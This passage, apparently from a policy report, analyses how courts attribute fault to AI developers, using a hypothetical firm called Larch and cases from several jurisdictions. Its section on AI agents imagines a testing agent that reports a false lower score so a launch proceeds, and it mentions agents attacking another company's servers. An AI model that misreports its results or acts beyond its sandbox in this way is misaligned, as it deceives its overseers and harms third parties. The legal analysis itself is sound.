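Even if an investigator establishes who at a company saw a warning and what each of them did about it, a court may still have to decide whether their knowledge or carelessness counts as the company's own. Lawyers call the rules for deciding this "attribution".

Attribution matters little when a law places a duty on the company itself and liability depends only on whether the company performed it. If Larch's published framework requires a signature and the model ships without one, California can sue under SB 53 without proving what anyone was thinking. But many laws punish only intentional, knowing or negligent breaches. Even SB 53 excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable. Suppose Larch announced that its model posed no biological risk, and the press officer believed this but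 the reviewer doubted it. Whether Larch acted in good faith depends on whose beliefs count as the company's.

### When any employee's fault is enough

In American federal criminal cases, a company is liable for a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. NYU's *What Does A Corporation Have to “Know” To Be Criminally Prosecuted?* traces this rule, called respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), back at least to *New York Central v. United States*. In that 1909 case, the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for illegal discounts that its managers had given. The employee can be quite junior, and courts have generally held companies liable even for acts the companies had forbidden.

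The rule treats both versions of Larch alike. If one employee's fault is enough for the offence, Larch is liable whether somebody bypassed a sound review or the review could never have worked. If the offence requires intent, however, the court cannot attribute a guilty mind to Larch from the evaluator's honest mix-up, so Larch might escape liability in both versions unless someone else acted dishonestly.

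Under this rule, Boeing was liable for its two pilots' deception no matter how well it had supervised them, so the small number of people involved could affect only how leniently prosecutors treated the company.

### The "directing mind"

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took a much narrower view under English law in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco shop had a poster offering washing powder at a shilling off. When the reduced packs ran out, an assistant filled the shelf with full-price ones and didn't tell the store manager. The manager had written "All special offers O.K." in the shop's record book that morning without checking the shelf. A pensioner paid the full price and complained, and magistrates fined Tesco £25.

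Tesco had a defence if another person had caused the offence and the company had taken all reasonable precautions, and the judges found that it met both conditions. In their view, only people who act *as* the company, normally its directors and other senior officers, represent its mind. The manager ran one of several hundred shops and took orders from above, so his lapse counted as another person's. Tesco's precautions included training him and sending an inspector every week, with an area controller and a regional director above the inspector.

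The first version of Larch would probably escape for the same reason, since the head of the evaluation team was in much the same position as the store manager. But Lord Reid warned that "a paper scheme and perfunctory efforts to enforce it" would not amount to due diligence. An assessor today might be troubled that, according to the judgment, the manager filled in the book for earlier days that week only after the complaint. If other managers did this too, Tesco's inspectors were relying on a record that proved very little.

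Lord Reid also asked how making a blameless employer liable could protect the public, since an employer who has done all he can can do no more. This is a good argument if the court knows what the company did. But when the company holds most of the evidence, a stricter rule at least avoids rewarding it for a convincing story.

The directing-mind rule works badly for firm-wide failures because it requires fault in someone senior enough to count as the company's mind. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge after leaving port with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. A public inquiry found fault at every level of the company, but the manslaughter case against it collapsed because prosecutors could not prove the crime against any one person who was its directing mind. According to LCCSA's *R v St Regis Paper Co Ltd* (2011), the Court of Appeal held that a paper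 company was not guilty of making false entries in a pollution record, because the dishonest intention belonged to its technical manager, who was not senior enough.

The second version of Larch might also escape liability. The best argument for holding it liable would be that, as Lord Reid accepted, a board can delegate some of its functions so fully that the delegate acts as the company. If Larch's directors had given the head of the product division complete discretion over releases, his fault could be Larch's.

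Tesco did worse in a later safety case, where the law placed the duty on the company itself and nobody had to show that a director knew about the failures. After a customer broke a hip, Tesco admitted guilt but argued that the failures were local to one store. HSM's *Tesco fined £733k after customer breaks hip* reports that the judge found Tesco highly culpable because area managers should have dealt with maintenance problems that staff had repeatedly reported through a call centre.

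### Adding up what employees know

American courts have sometimes treated a company as knowing everything its employees know between them. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1987. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. One customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by presenting several cheques at once, and the bank did not report the withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it.

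The appeals court upheld 31 convictions. It reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among departments and should not be able to plead innocence on the grounds that nobody combined it.

To convict the bank, the jury had to find that it had acted wilfully as well as with knowledge, either because an employee deliberately failed to report or because of "flagrant organizational indifference". To judge indifference, jurors could look at how the bank had informed staff about the law, checked their compliance, responded to information and carried out its own policies. They also heard that a head teller had once chosen not to file a report because the man was "a good customer".

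Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) says the doctrine appears only sporadically in case law. The most important limit comes from the D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010), a civil case about a consultancy that advised the American nuclear regulator without disclosing possible conflicts of interest. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who knowingly make false claims for government money. The trial judge had let the jury pool what all the company's employees knew. The appeals court set aside the False Claims Act verdict because pooling could turn a failure of communication into fraud even if every employee had acted honestly.

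The D.C. Circuit distinguished the bank's case partly because proof of intent there had depended on particular employees. That distinction is debatable, since the bank's jury could also have convicted on organisational indifference. But the court still let the government prove its case by using a company's systems and structure to show that the company had been reckless or had deliberately avoided the truth. National Law Review's *DC Circuit Rejects Collective Knowledge* therefore advised companies to examine their processes as carefully as their "bad apple" employees.

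Prosecutors kept using the doctrine. In 2016 a jury convicted the Californian utility PG&E of five pipeline safety offences, after one of its gas pipelines exploded in 2010 and killed eight people. Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2016) describes this as a conviction based on collective knowledge. The offences included failing to gather information about possible threats to its pipelines, according to AP's *PG&E Found Guilty of Obstructing Investigators* (2016). The jurors convicted on only five of the 11 safety counts, so they did not just assume that a company of that size must have known everything.

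Pooled knowledge doesn't distinguish the two versions of Larch. In each, one employee may have seen the score of 71 and another may have known which model produced it, so the company would "know" that its model was dangerous even though no employee did. Organisational indifference distinguishes them much better, because the first Larch employed a reviewer who had caught two similar mistakes, whereas in the second an executive received a written doubt about the score and released the model without checking it.

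### Crimes by senior managers

Britain has largely stopped relying on the Tesco rule. Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, an organisation commits an offence whenever a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in deciding how to run all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in running them. An earlier law applied this rule only to specified economic crimes. Section 250 passed Parliament quietly and without amendment, according to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

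Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) explains that actual influence over decisions matters more than a job title. The manager does not need permission to commit the crime. According to the law firm Travers Smith, the government's notes say the act need only have been of a type the manager had authority to perform. Larch's head of product would almost certainly qualify. The head of its evaluation team might not, though a prosecutor could argue that someone who clears every release helps run a substantial part of the business.

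Baker McKenzie's *The new senior manager test* (2026) says that a company cannot defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures, and Hargreaves's *Section 250* (2026) says the same about compliance frameworks of any quality. A developer with excellent controls is therefore guilty if one senior manager secretly commits a crime, while a developer with terrible controls is not guilty under this section if no senior manager committed one. This makes some sense, because senior managers can override controls that would stop anyone else. But because the section depends on who committed the crime, it does little to help a court judge whether the safety review was any good.

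It also creates no new duty. No British statute specifically makes it a crime to release a model without adequate review, so the head of product would have to commit some other offence, such as fraud by lying to customers about the tests. Companies incorporated abroad are covered, except where all the conduct took place outside the United Kingdom and would not have been an offence if the company had done it itself. That exception could protect many American developers.

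### Judging how the company was organised

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 lets British juries convict a company without finding a director guilty. An organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. Senior management's part must be a substantial element in the breach.

A breach is gross if the organisation's conduct falls far below what people could reasonably expect. Jurors must consider any failure to comply with health and safety law, how serious it was and how great a risk of death it posed. They may also consider whether attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices encouraged the failure or led people to tolerate it. A routine practice among Larch's staff of shipping models without signatures would be relevant even if no written policy allowed it.

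The first conviction, in 2011, was a fairly easy test of this approach. Cotswold Geotechnical was convicted after a pit collapsed on a young geologist and killed him. The company was small and its managing director controlled the work himself, so prosecutors had little trouble linking the failure to senior management.

If someone died because of Larch's model, one missed signature would probably not be a gross breach. The second version would be a much stronger case because senior managers had arranged a review that nobody could enforce. But prosecutors would still have to show that Larch owed a duty to a stranger whom somebody else killed with a pathogen, and that the bad review caused the death. Either might be harder to prove than the organisational failure.

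Australia's Criminal Code goes further by applying the idea to federal offences in general. Under section 12.3, a court can attribute intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that expressly or tacitly authorised or permitted an offence. Prosecutors can prove that authorisation or permission by showing that its corporate culture directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach, or that the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance.

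The Code defines culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company generally or in the part of it where the offence took place. One team's bad habits could therefore establish the company's fault, even if the rest of the company was sound. For negligence, section 12.4 lets a court look at the company's conduct as a whole, and inadequate supervision or a failure to get information to the right people can be evidence of negligence. The second Larch withheld the raw results from its reviewer, which closely fits that description.

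Prosecutors have rarely relied on the culture provisions, so there is no leading case to show how much evidence they need.

### Reading a state of mind from a system

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, has proposed a way to make such judgements more precise. In *Systems Intentionality* (2024), she argues that companies reveal their states of mind through the systems, policies and practices they actually use. On this view, a court can infer a company's intention from what its system was set up to do, much as it infers a person's intention from a plan they repeatedly follow. It doesn't have to find an executive who intended the result.

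Justice Gordon cited Bant's model in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), in which Australia's High Court upheld a finding of unconscionable conduct against a training college that had removed safeguards from its enrolment process. This was a civil case, so it does not establish that a court would infer criminal intent from a system in the same way.

The model would give different results for the two versions of Larch. The first company's system was set up to stop unsafe releases, and one employee departed from it. The second company's system let the head of product launch on schedule whatever the reviewer thought, and it worked as the company had arranged.

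A gap in a system is harder to interpret. *Corporate Evil* (2024) argues that omissions and gaps built into a system may be understood as choices. But a company may leave a gap because nobody thought of it, and a court that treated every gap as intentional would no longer distinguish intention from carelessness. The argument is much stronger when the company knows about the gap and leaves it open. After the first unauthorised change to Grok, for example, xAI could hardly call the same weakness an oversight.

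### Failing to prevent someone else's crime

Britain also has offences of failing to prevent particular crimes. The law firm WFW mentions two, for bribery under the Bribery Act 2010 and for fraud under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. The fraud offence applies only to large organisations. If an employee or someone else acting for the company commits the crime to benefit it, the company is guilty unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery or reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

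Few companies have tested this defence in court. In *R v Skansen Interiors* (2018), a small refurbishment firm argued that its general policies on honesty and its payment controls were adequate for a business of its size. The firm had itself reported the bribery, but the jury convicted it. Jurors give no reasons, so we can't learn from the verdict what better procedures would have been.

This approach comes closest of them all to separating a team error from a firm-wide failure. The company's liability depends on its procedures, and it must produce the evidence, which it usually holds. The first Larch could show the rule on signatures, the deputy's appointment and the two mix-ups the reviewer had caught. A prosecutor would reply that a cheap software lock would have stopped the release, but procedures can be reasonable without being perfect. The second Larch would have very little evidence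 that its procedures were reasonable.

No such offence covers unsafe AI releases. A legislature could create one, but it would have to specify what a company must prevent, perhaps using the test suggested earlier for a material failure. After a conviction, the judge would still have much to decide, because the offence would cover both careless companies and those that left the gap on purpose.

### Negligence under the EU's AI Act

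The European Commission's *Article 101* (2026) allows the Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the AI Act's rules. It does not specify whose intention or negligence counts.

The best guide is probably *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21), a judgment on data protection from December 2023. Berlin's data protection authority had fined a property company more than €14 million for keeping tenants' personal data for too long. German law appeared to require the authority to trace the breach to an identified person who represented the company. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that requirement and held that a company is responsible for breaches by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf, even if its management neither took part nor knew.

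The court also required fault, so a company can be fined only for an intentional or negligent breach. But a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it actually realised this.

If the court read the AI Act in the same way, the Commission would not need to name the person who made the mistake at Larch. This would help when records are missing or when dozens of people took part in a release. In the first version, the company could then also be liable for an evaluator's carelessness. The Commission would have to distinguish the two versions when it set the fine, and Article 101 requires it to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach in doing so.

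The comparison may not hold, because the two laws have different purposes and no court has yet interpreted Article 101. It is also easier for a company to know that it is keeping old tenancy records than that a safety test is inadequate. A developer could argue that it wasn't negligent because experts disagreed about which tests were good enough.

### Can a company deserve blame?

A basic objection to all of this is that companies have no minds, so only people can be guilty. ANZSOG's *Guilty corporate minds* (2022) acknowledges that laws designed for individuals are difficult to apply to companies, which have no minds. Lord Reid started from the same point in the Tesco case, and he treated the minds of senior officers as the company's own. That works when a director is guilty, but gives the wrong answer when the fault lies in how the company makes decisions.

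Suppose three members of a release committee vote separately on two questions, and a model ships if both get a majority:

| Member | Were the tests adequate? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Would this member release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company releases the model, although two of the committee's three members think it should not. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit used cases like this in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that a group's judgements can differ from those of its members. Nobody on the committee wants a reckless release, and examining each member's mind would not explain why it happens.

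Blaming the company seems reasonable if somebody pointed out the flaw in the voting rule and the company kept the rule, even though a company has no feelings. A sceptic could still deny that the committee deserves blame, since a badly wired thermostat also produces results nobody wants. But a company, unlike a thermostat, can consider reasons for changing its procedures, and it has people whose job is to act on them.

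The objection is more persuasive as an argument about punishment. Shareholders and employees bear much of the cost of a fine, and most of them did nothing wrong. That is a good reason to choose penalties carefully and to pursue guilty individuals as well, but it doesn't show that the company was faultless. A civil fine meant to make the company improve its controls also requires much less moral blame than a criminal conviction.

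### Is culture too vague to prove?

Defence lawyers have good reason to distrust the word "culture". A company with thousands of employees has many cultures, and a prosecutor can nearly always find a few embarrassing messages. Managers may also have no fair warning of what the law requires if a jury can convict them for a bad culture.

Much of the problem goes away if the prosecutor has to prove company practices, such as the ones the jury considered in the Bank of New England case. At an AI developer, these would include granting waivers and leaving alerts unanswered, and the company could dispute how often these happened.

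A practice in one office may say little about another, however, so a prosecutor should also have to connect the practice to the breach.

### When an AI agent commits the act

Most attribution rules assume that a person did something wrong. Suppose Larch had handed its testing to an AI agent, which had access to the correct results but reported the lower score so the launch could go ahead on time. No employee would have mislabelled a file or lied.

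Respondeat superior would be difficult to apply because an AI agent isn't an employee and can't commit a crime. Section 250 requires an offence by a senior manager. The failure-to-prevent offences require a crime by a person associated with the company, and the agent isn't a legal person. A court also probably wouldn't add the agent's information to the collective knowledge of the staff, especially if no human had read it.

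*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) uses the term "responsibility gap", which Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004, for harm that nobody can properly answer for. The usual argument is that developers can't control or foresee everything an autonomous system does, so it is unfair to blame them for the harm. Krook also compares systems of many agents to companies with a "many hands" problem, where so many people contribute to a bad outcome that none is clearly responsible.

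This argument is strongest when the law requires someone to have intended the particular act. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack on Hugging Face, and calling it intentional because the agents pursued it would attribute to the company a purpose that none of its staff had. The argument is much weaker for negligence, because a developer may be unable to predict which servers its agents will attack but still know that they might escape a badly isolated environment.

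Courts can therefore look at the human decisions that came before the agent's act. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over automated currency trades, Singapore's Court of Appeal examined what the programmer of the trading software had known and intended. But that software followed fixed rules, so his knowledge was a good guide to what it would do. An AI agent's developer may know far less about how the agent will behave, so what the developer knew about the controls around the agent is likely to be more useful evidence.

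Bant's approach is well suited to automated processes. In an editorial for ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, she pointed out that automation may leave little or no human involvement in the process that causes harm, which makes the existing attribution rules even less suitable. If Larch let an agent file its own results and never checked them, that arrangement would be part of the company's testing system, and somebody would have chosen or accepted it. A company that checked a sample of the agent's reports against the raw data would have a much stronger claim to have taken the danger seriously.

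Krook proposes holding developers responsible for public harm and systemic risks through corporate governance and strict liability offences, which require no proof of fault. Strict liability would close the gap and encourage companies to be careful with agents they don't fully understand. But it would treat a developer with good controls the same as one with none, unless the statute allowed a defence of reasonable precautions. Duties that already fall on the company itself, such as those in SB 53 and Article 55 of the AI Act, avoid much of the difficulty because the company can breach them without an agent having a guilty mind.

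### The two versions of Larch under each rule

The table uses the original example, in which a human evaluator swapped the files. It assumes that the release involved an offence or breach of the kind each rule covers.

| Rule | Sound review, but the model ships without the sick reviewer's signature | Reviewer sees only a summary and cannot stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| American employer's liability | Liable if an employee had the fault the offence requires | Liable on the same condition |
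| Directing mind | Not liable | Probably not liable, unless a director was at fault or the board had fully delegated releases to the head of product |
| Collective knowledge | Larch might "know" of the danger, but indifference would be hard to prove | Larch might "know" of the danger, and the ignored note is evidence of indifference |
| UK senior-manager rule | Probably not liable, because the head of the evaluation team may be too junior | Liable if the head of product committed an offence himself |
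| UK corporate manslaughter, if someone died | Unlikely to be a gross breach | Possibly liable, though the duty of care and the cause of death would be in dispute |
| Australian corporate culture | Probably not liable, unless missing signatures were normal in that team | Good case for liability |
| Systems intentionality (a theory with limited support in the courts so far) | The system was meant to stop the release, so the fault is not Larch's | The system put the launch first, so the fault is Larch's |
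| Failure to prevent, if a law extended it to unsafe releases | Good prospect of a defence | Little prospect of a defence |
| EU AI Act, if courts follow *Deutsche Wohnen* | Liable if an employee was negligent, with a case for a lower fine | Liable if the company was negligent, with a case for a higher fine |

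## Who answers for the controls inside and outside the company

A regulator that has proved its case against Larch may also want to hold some of Larch's people responsible. For each control, it needs to know who had to design it, who had to run it and who had to notice if it wasn't working. These are often different people, and a job that everyone assumes belongs to someone else may belong to nobody. This is one reasonable way to divide the work:

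| Who | Designing the control | Running it | Noticing that it doesn't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Approve the framework and decide who can stop a release | Read safety reports and step in when necessary | Ask for information that executives have not selected, for example from internal audit |
| Chief executive | Give safety staff enough time, people and authority | Make release decisions as the framework requires | Act on warnings and pass serious ones to the board |
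| Head of safety | Set tests and thresholds | Make sure the tests and reviews happen | Report failures upwards, including a lack of power to prevent them |
| Release team | Point out steps that cannot work | Carry out each step and record it | Report mistakes, including their own |
| Outside evaluator | Agree on a test that fits the danger | Run it competently | Report what the test found and what it could not cover |

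In the second version of Larch, the reviewer did her job and even noticed that the score looked wrong. The fault was in the design, so the regulator should look for whoever decided that she would see only a summary and could not delay a launch. That could be the head of the product division, a chief executive who approved his plan, or directors who never asked who could stop a release.

### What Delaware expects of directors

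OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law largely determines what their directors owe them. The duty to oversee a company's controls comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reasonable system for getting important information to them.

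Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors can breach this duty by making no attempt to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. In both cases they must know that they are failing to do their job, which the courts call bad faith. Carelessness is not enough, and most large Delaware companies have adopted a clause that protects directors from paying damages for it.

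Shareholders rarely win such claims, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the court allowed one to proceed past a motion to dismiss. Three people had died after eating listeria-contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell. Managers had received worrying reports about the company's factories, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The company pointed out that it had complied with food regulations and that inspectors visited its factories. The court held that neither fact meant the directors themselves had tried to monitor the company's most important risk.

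A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in September 2021. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that managers told directors about safety only when they chose to, and that the board treated the first 737 MAX crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge let the claim against the directors proceed. Eight months earlier, prosecutors had treated the deception of the aviation authority as the work of two pilots. Both views could be right, because a board that never asks about safety can miss a deception it took no part in.

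The Boeing directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. No court decided whether the allegations were true.

### When the board never receives a safety report

Directors who never asked for safety reports are in the weakest position. Keeping a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it is probably as central to a frontier developer's business as food safety was to Blue Bell's, and developers would find that hard to deny given their own frameworks. If a board's minutes showed no discussion of safety tests before several major releases, shareholders could ask a court to infer that the directors had made no attempt at oversight.

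A board that receives poor reports is much safer from liability. Hackers used software made by SolarWinds to break into American government networks in an attack discovered in December 2020. Shareholders alleged that the board had heard nothing about cybersecurity from the responsible committee for more than two years. A Delaware judge dismissed the claim in 2022 because the company did have a committee responsible for cybersecurity. He thought the reporting was below standard, but not so bad that it implied bad faith.

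The directors of the second Larch would probably escape liability for the same reason. They had a review, however feeble, and may have believed in it. A firm-wide failure therefore doesn't make the directors liable in Delaware, and a regulator shouldn't treat the dismissal of a shareholders' claim as evidence that the controls were sound.

The SolarWinds judge also doubted whether the duty extended beyond breaches of the law to ordinary business risks. This may matter less for large AI developers now that SB 53 requires them to follow their own frameworks. Directors who knew the company was ignoring its framework would be tolerating an illegal act, which Delaware courts treat much more severely than a bad business decision.

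Even a successful claim does little for the victims, because shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the interests of people the company affects, but Delaware law doesn't let those people sue if the directors fail to do so. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which controls the company, may be reluctant to sue directors it chose.

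### Officers have the duty too

Directors meet a few times a year and depend on what executives tell them. In January 2023, a Delaware judge held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders had alleged that the former head of human resources at McDonald's ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge reasoned that officers must gather information about their own area, report serious problems upwards and not consciously ignore warnings. The judge later dismissed the whole case, so the shareholders never proved a breach.

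An officer's duty normally covers only his own department, though a chief executive's covers the whole company. Larch's head of product would be responsible for releases, and he had the reviewer's note. But shareholders would have to show that he acted in bad faith, as they would with a director. He might have thought a single odd score was unimportant, but that excuse would be much less believable if he had received several similar notes.

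The ruling is most useful when a board asked the right questions and executives gave it false answers. In that case the directors tried to oversee the company, and the executives may have breached their own duty by keeping the directors uninformed.

### How British banks name a responsible manager

Britain's Senior Managers Regime is meant to establish who is responsible before anything goes wrong. It began for banks in March 2016, after a financial crisis in which senior bankers could often blame a bad decision on a committee or a subordinate. A bank must get regulators' approval before someone takes a senior management role. It also gives the regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities and a map of how the roles fit together.

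If the bank then breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area. It has to prove that the manager didn't take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped this requirement before it took effect.

Whether a manager acted reasonably depends on what they knew or should have known at the time, not on what became obvious later. The Financial Conduct Authority looks at whether the manager delegated work to suitable people, kept checking it and acted on concerns. A manager can rely on other people's work, but not blindly. TSB's chief information officer, for example, was fined for trusting a supplier's assurances.

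This is a much lower standard than bad faith. The fine also affects the manager more directly, because British financial firms are not allowed to pay a penalty that the Authority imposes on one of their employees, whereas insurers paid the entire Boeing settlement.

### What an AI developer would have to do

SB 53 and the EU's AI Act penalise developers, not the executives who run their reviews. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked for guidance on what senior managers should do to prevent harm from AI, but it was looking at financial firms that use AI. The proposed FRONTIER Act comes a little closer to addressing developers' executives, because auditors would examine how a developer empowers the senior people who carry out its framework.

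A full equivalent would start with a list of the jobs that a senior person must be responsible for, including setting thresholds, testing models, isolating test environments, approving releases, monitoring models in use and reporting incidents. Larch would name one executive for each job and send the regulator a new list whenever a job moved to someone else. After the reported break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team, a regulator with such a list could have checked who had taken over each risk.

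Each statement would also have to describe the executive's powers. If Larch named its reviewer as responsible for release safety, it would have to state that she could not open the raw results or delay a launch. A regulator could reject that statement immediately. This may be the regime's most useful feature for AI, because it would expose a bad design while the company still had time to fix it, before anything dangerous was released.

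The reasonable-steps test would work less well under current law, since it applies only after the company has broken a rule. The second Larch complied with SB 53, so no manager could be responsible for a breach. For personal duties to work, the law would therefore need a stricter rule for companies, such as a requirement that the review be adequate.

Experienced safety researchers might refuse a job that exposed them to fines for failing to prevent harms nobody fully understands. Those who accepted might spend their time on paperwork to protect themselves, and TSB's systems still failed despite plenty of signed statements. Approving executives in advance would also require a regulator that could judge their competence, and the AI Office is already short of staff. Requiring companies to list who is responsible for what, without an approval process, would be cheaper and would give investigators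 much of what they need.

### Florida's case against Sam Altman

On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, under state law. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and released it carelessly, and that Altman is personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct".

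Some of Florida's allegations against Altman would fit almost any chief executive. The state alleges that he generally controlled, approved and ratified the harmful conduct, and that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. If conduct like this were enough for personal liability, a chief executive would be liable whenever the company was.

The allegations about GPT-4o are more specific. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch to the day before a rival Google release and cut months of necessary testing to one week. When safety staff demanded more time, Altman allegedly "personally overruled them". This allegation can be tested, because there should be messages, meeting notes or witnesses. But the state gives no direct source for it. Its only citation in that paragraph is a press article, cited for an employee's remark that the company had planned its launch party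 before knowing whether the model was safe.

OpenAI said in 2024 that it had not cut corners on safety, though it acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams. Altman could also argue that someone has to make the final decision when staff disagree. OpenAI's current framework gives that decision to the chief executive or someone he designates, so overruling the safety staff would not necessarily break the framework's rules. Much would depend on which tests the framework in force in 2024 required and what Altman knew about those still missing.

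Florida also alleges that, at a board meeting in December 2022, Altman assured directors that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4. The directors asked for proof and allegedly learned that the panel had not approved some of them. Altman also allegedly failed to mention a product released without a required safety review. If this is true, the directors did what Delaware law expects by asking for proof, but Altman's inaccurate assurance made their oversight less effective.

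Many of these claims come from a New Yorker article and other press reports, and Florida pleads everything except the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief", meaning it doesn't claim direct knowledge. The complaint also covers the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 for lack of candour, and his return within days. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that a law firm had reviewed the dismissal and found that it resulted from a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Florida counters by citing accounts that the investigators never wrote a report.

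Florida's legal standard is easier to meet than Delaware's would be, because Florida would not need to prove that Altman acted in bad faith towards OpenAI. Its consumer protection law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, including those where the defendant should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. A Florida appeals court held in *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008) that a company's owner or officer can be personally liable if he took part in the deceptive practice or had some control over it.

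Florida may have trouble getting Altman himself into court. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT as* reports that a footnote in every federal filing reserved his right to argue that Florida's courts have no jurisdiction over him, since he lives in California. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), Florida's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from the chief executive of a convenience store chain because he had acted only for the company and outside the state. A woman had sued him after an attack at a Florida shop. The court left an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct, which helps explain why Florida stresses Altman's personal part in the alleged deception.

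In 2025, two co-founders of another AI company made a similar objection in a chatbot case, according to *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). They argued that they had no connection to Florida and that the court had no reason to look past the company to reach them.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, but a judge sent it back to state court in September because the claims rest on state law (Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)). The jurisdiction argument could remove Altman from the case without any finding about what he did. In September, Florida also asked for an order to stop him and OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

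OpenAI has responded mainly with a general statement. A spokesperson said the company was committed to working with states on policies for "the entire AI industry—not just one company", according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

Texas filed a similar suit on 23 October. It too seeks to hold Altman personally liable for his direct involvement and for deceptive statements he allegedly made about OpenAI's products (Biometric Update's *Texas sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT safety and age verification*). The claim about his statements may be easier to prove, because Texas can quote him and doesn't have to reconstruct who decided what inside the company. OpenAI replied that it had worked with experts to improve ChatGPT and build more safeguards (FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*).

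### The safety officer as scapegoat

Naming individuals can also put the blame on the wrong person. The head of safety usually has the most relevant job title and has written the most about the danger, and so is the easiest to accuse. Larch's reviewer had put her doubts about the score in writing, so an investigator who asked only who knew of the problem would find her before finding the head of product who ignored her.

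SolarWinds' directors escaped the shareholders' claim, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company and its head of information security in 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about weak security. A judge threw out most of the case the next year, and the regulator dropped the rest in 2025. Because the case concerned statements to investors, it wasn't simply an attempt to punish him for being hacked. But security staff elsewhere could reasonably conclude that the person who records a weakness faces more legal risk than the people who decline to pay for fixing it.

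The authority should therefore ask what the officer could have done. Thomas Haider was the chief compliance officer of the money transfer company MoneyGram, whose agents had taken part in frauds against its customers. American officials said he had the power to cut off suspect agents and didn't use it. In 2017 he accepted responsibility for failing to do so, paid $250,000 and agreed to a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters. If the sales department had been able to overrule him every time, the case against him would have been much weaker.

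An officer who lacks the power to stop a release still has a responsibility to report the danger to someone who can act, and not to sign a statement she knows to be false. If Larch's reviewer had approved the release to avoid an argument, she would share the blame. She could not reasonably be blamed for failing to stop it when the company had given her no power to do so.

### When the company dismisses someone

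A company can make the opposite mistake and present it as accountability. Larch could sack its evaluator and the head of her team, announce that it had dealt with those responsible, and leave its review process unchanged. The next evaluator could then make the same error with the same result.

James Reason, a psychologist who studied accident-prone organisations, recommended a "substitution test" for such cases. The investigator imagines another competent person in the same job, with the same information and deadlines, and asks whether that person might have done the same. If so, dismissing the employee probably won't prevent the next failure. At Larch, any evaluator might one day swap two files, but most heads of product could have opened the file when a reviewer questioned the score.

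Dismissals are sometimes right, particularly for people who hid a danger or ignored warnings. In 2014, General Motors dismissed 15 employees, more than half of them senior managers or executives, over a faulty ignition switch. Prosecutors still took action against the company the following year. The dismissals may have been deserved, but they could not show whether news of the next defect would reach the people who decided on recalls.

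An authority should also look at who kept their jobs. If the company dismissed only junior staff and kept everyone who set the launch date, the authority should check the company's account of the failure. Departing employees may be useful witnesses, although some will have a grievance and others will have signed agreements that make them reluctant to talk.

### Outside evaluators

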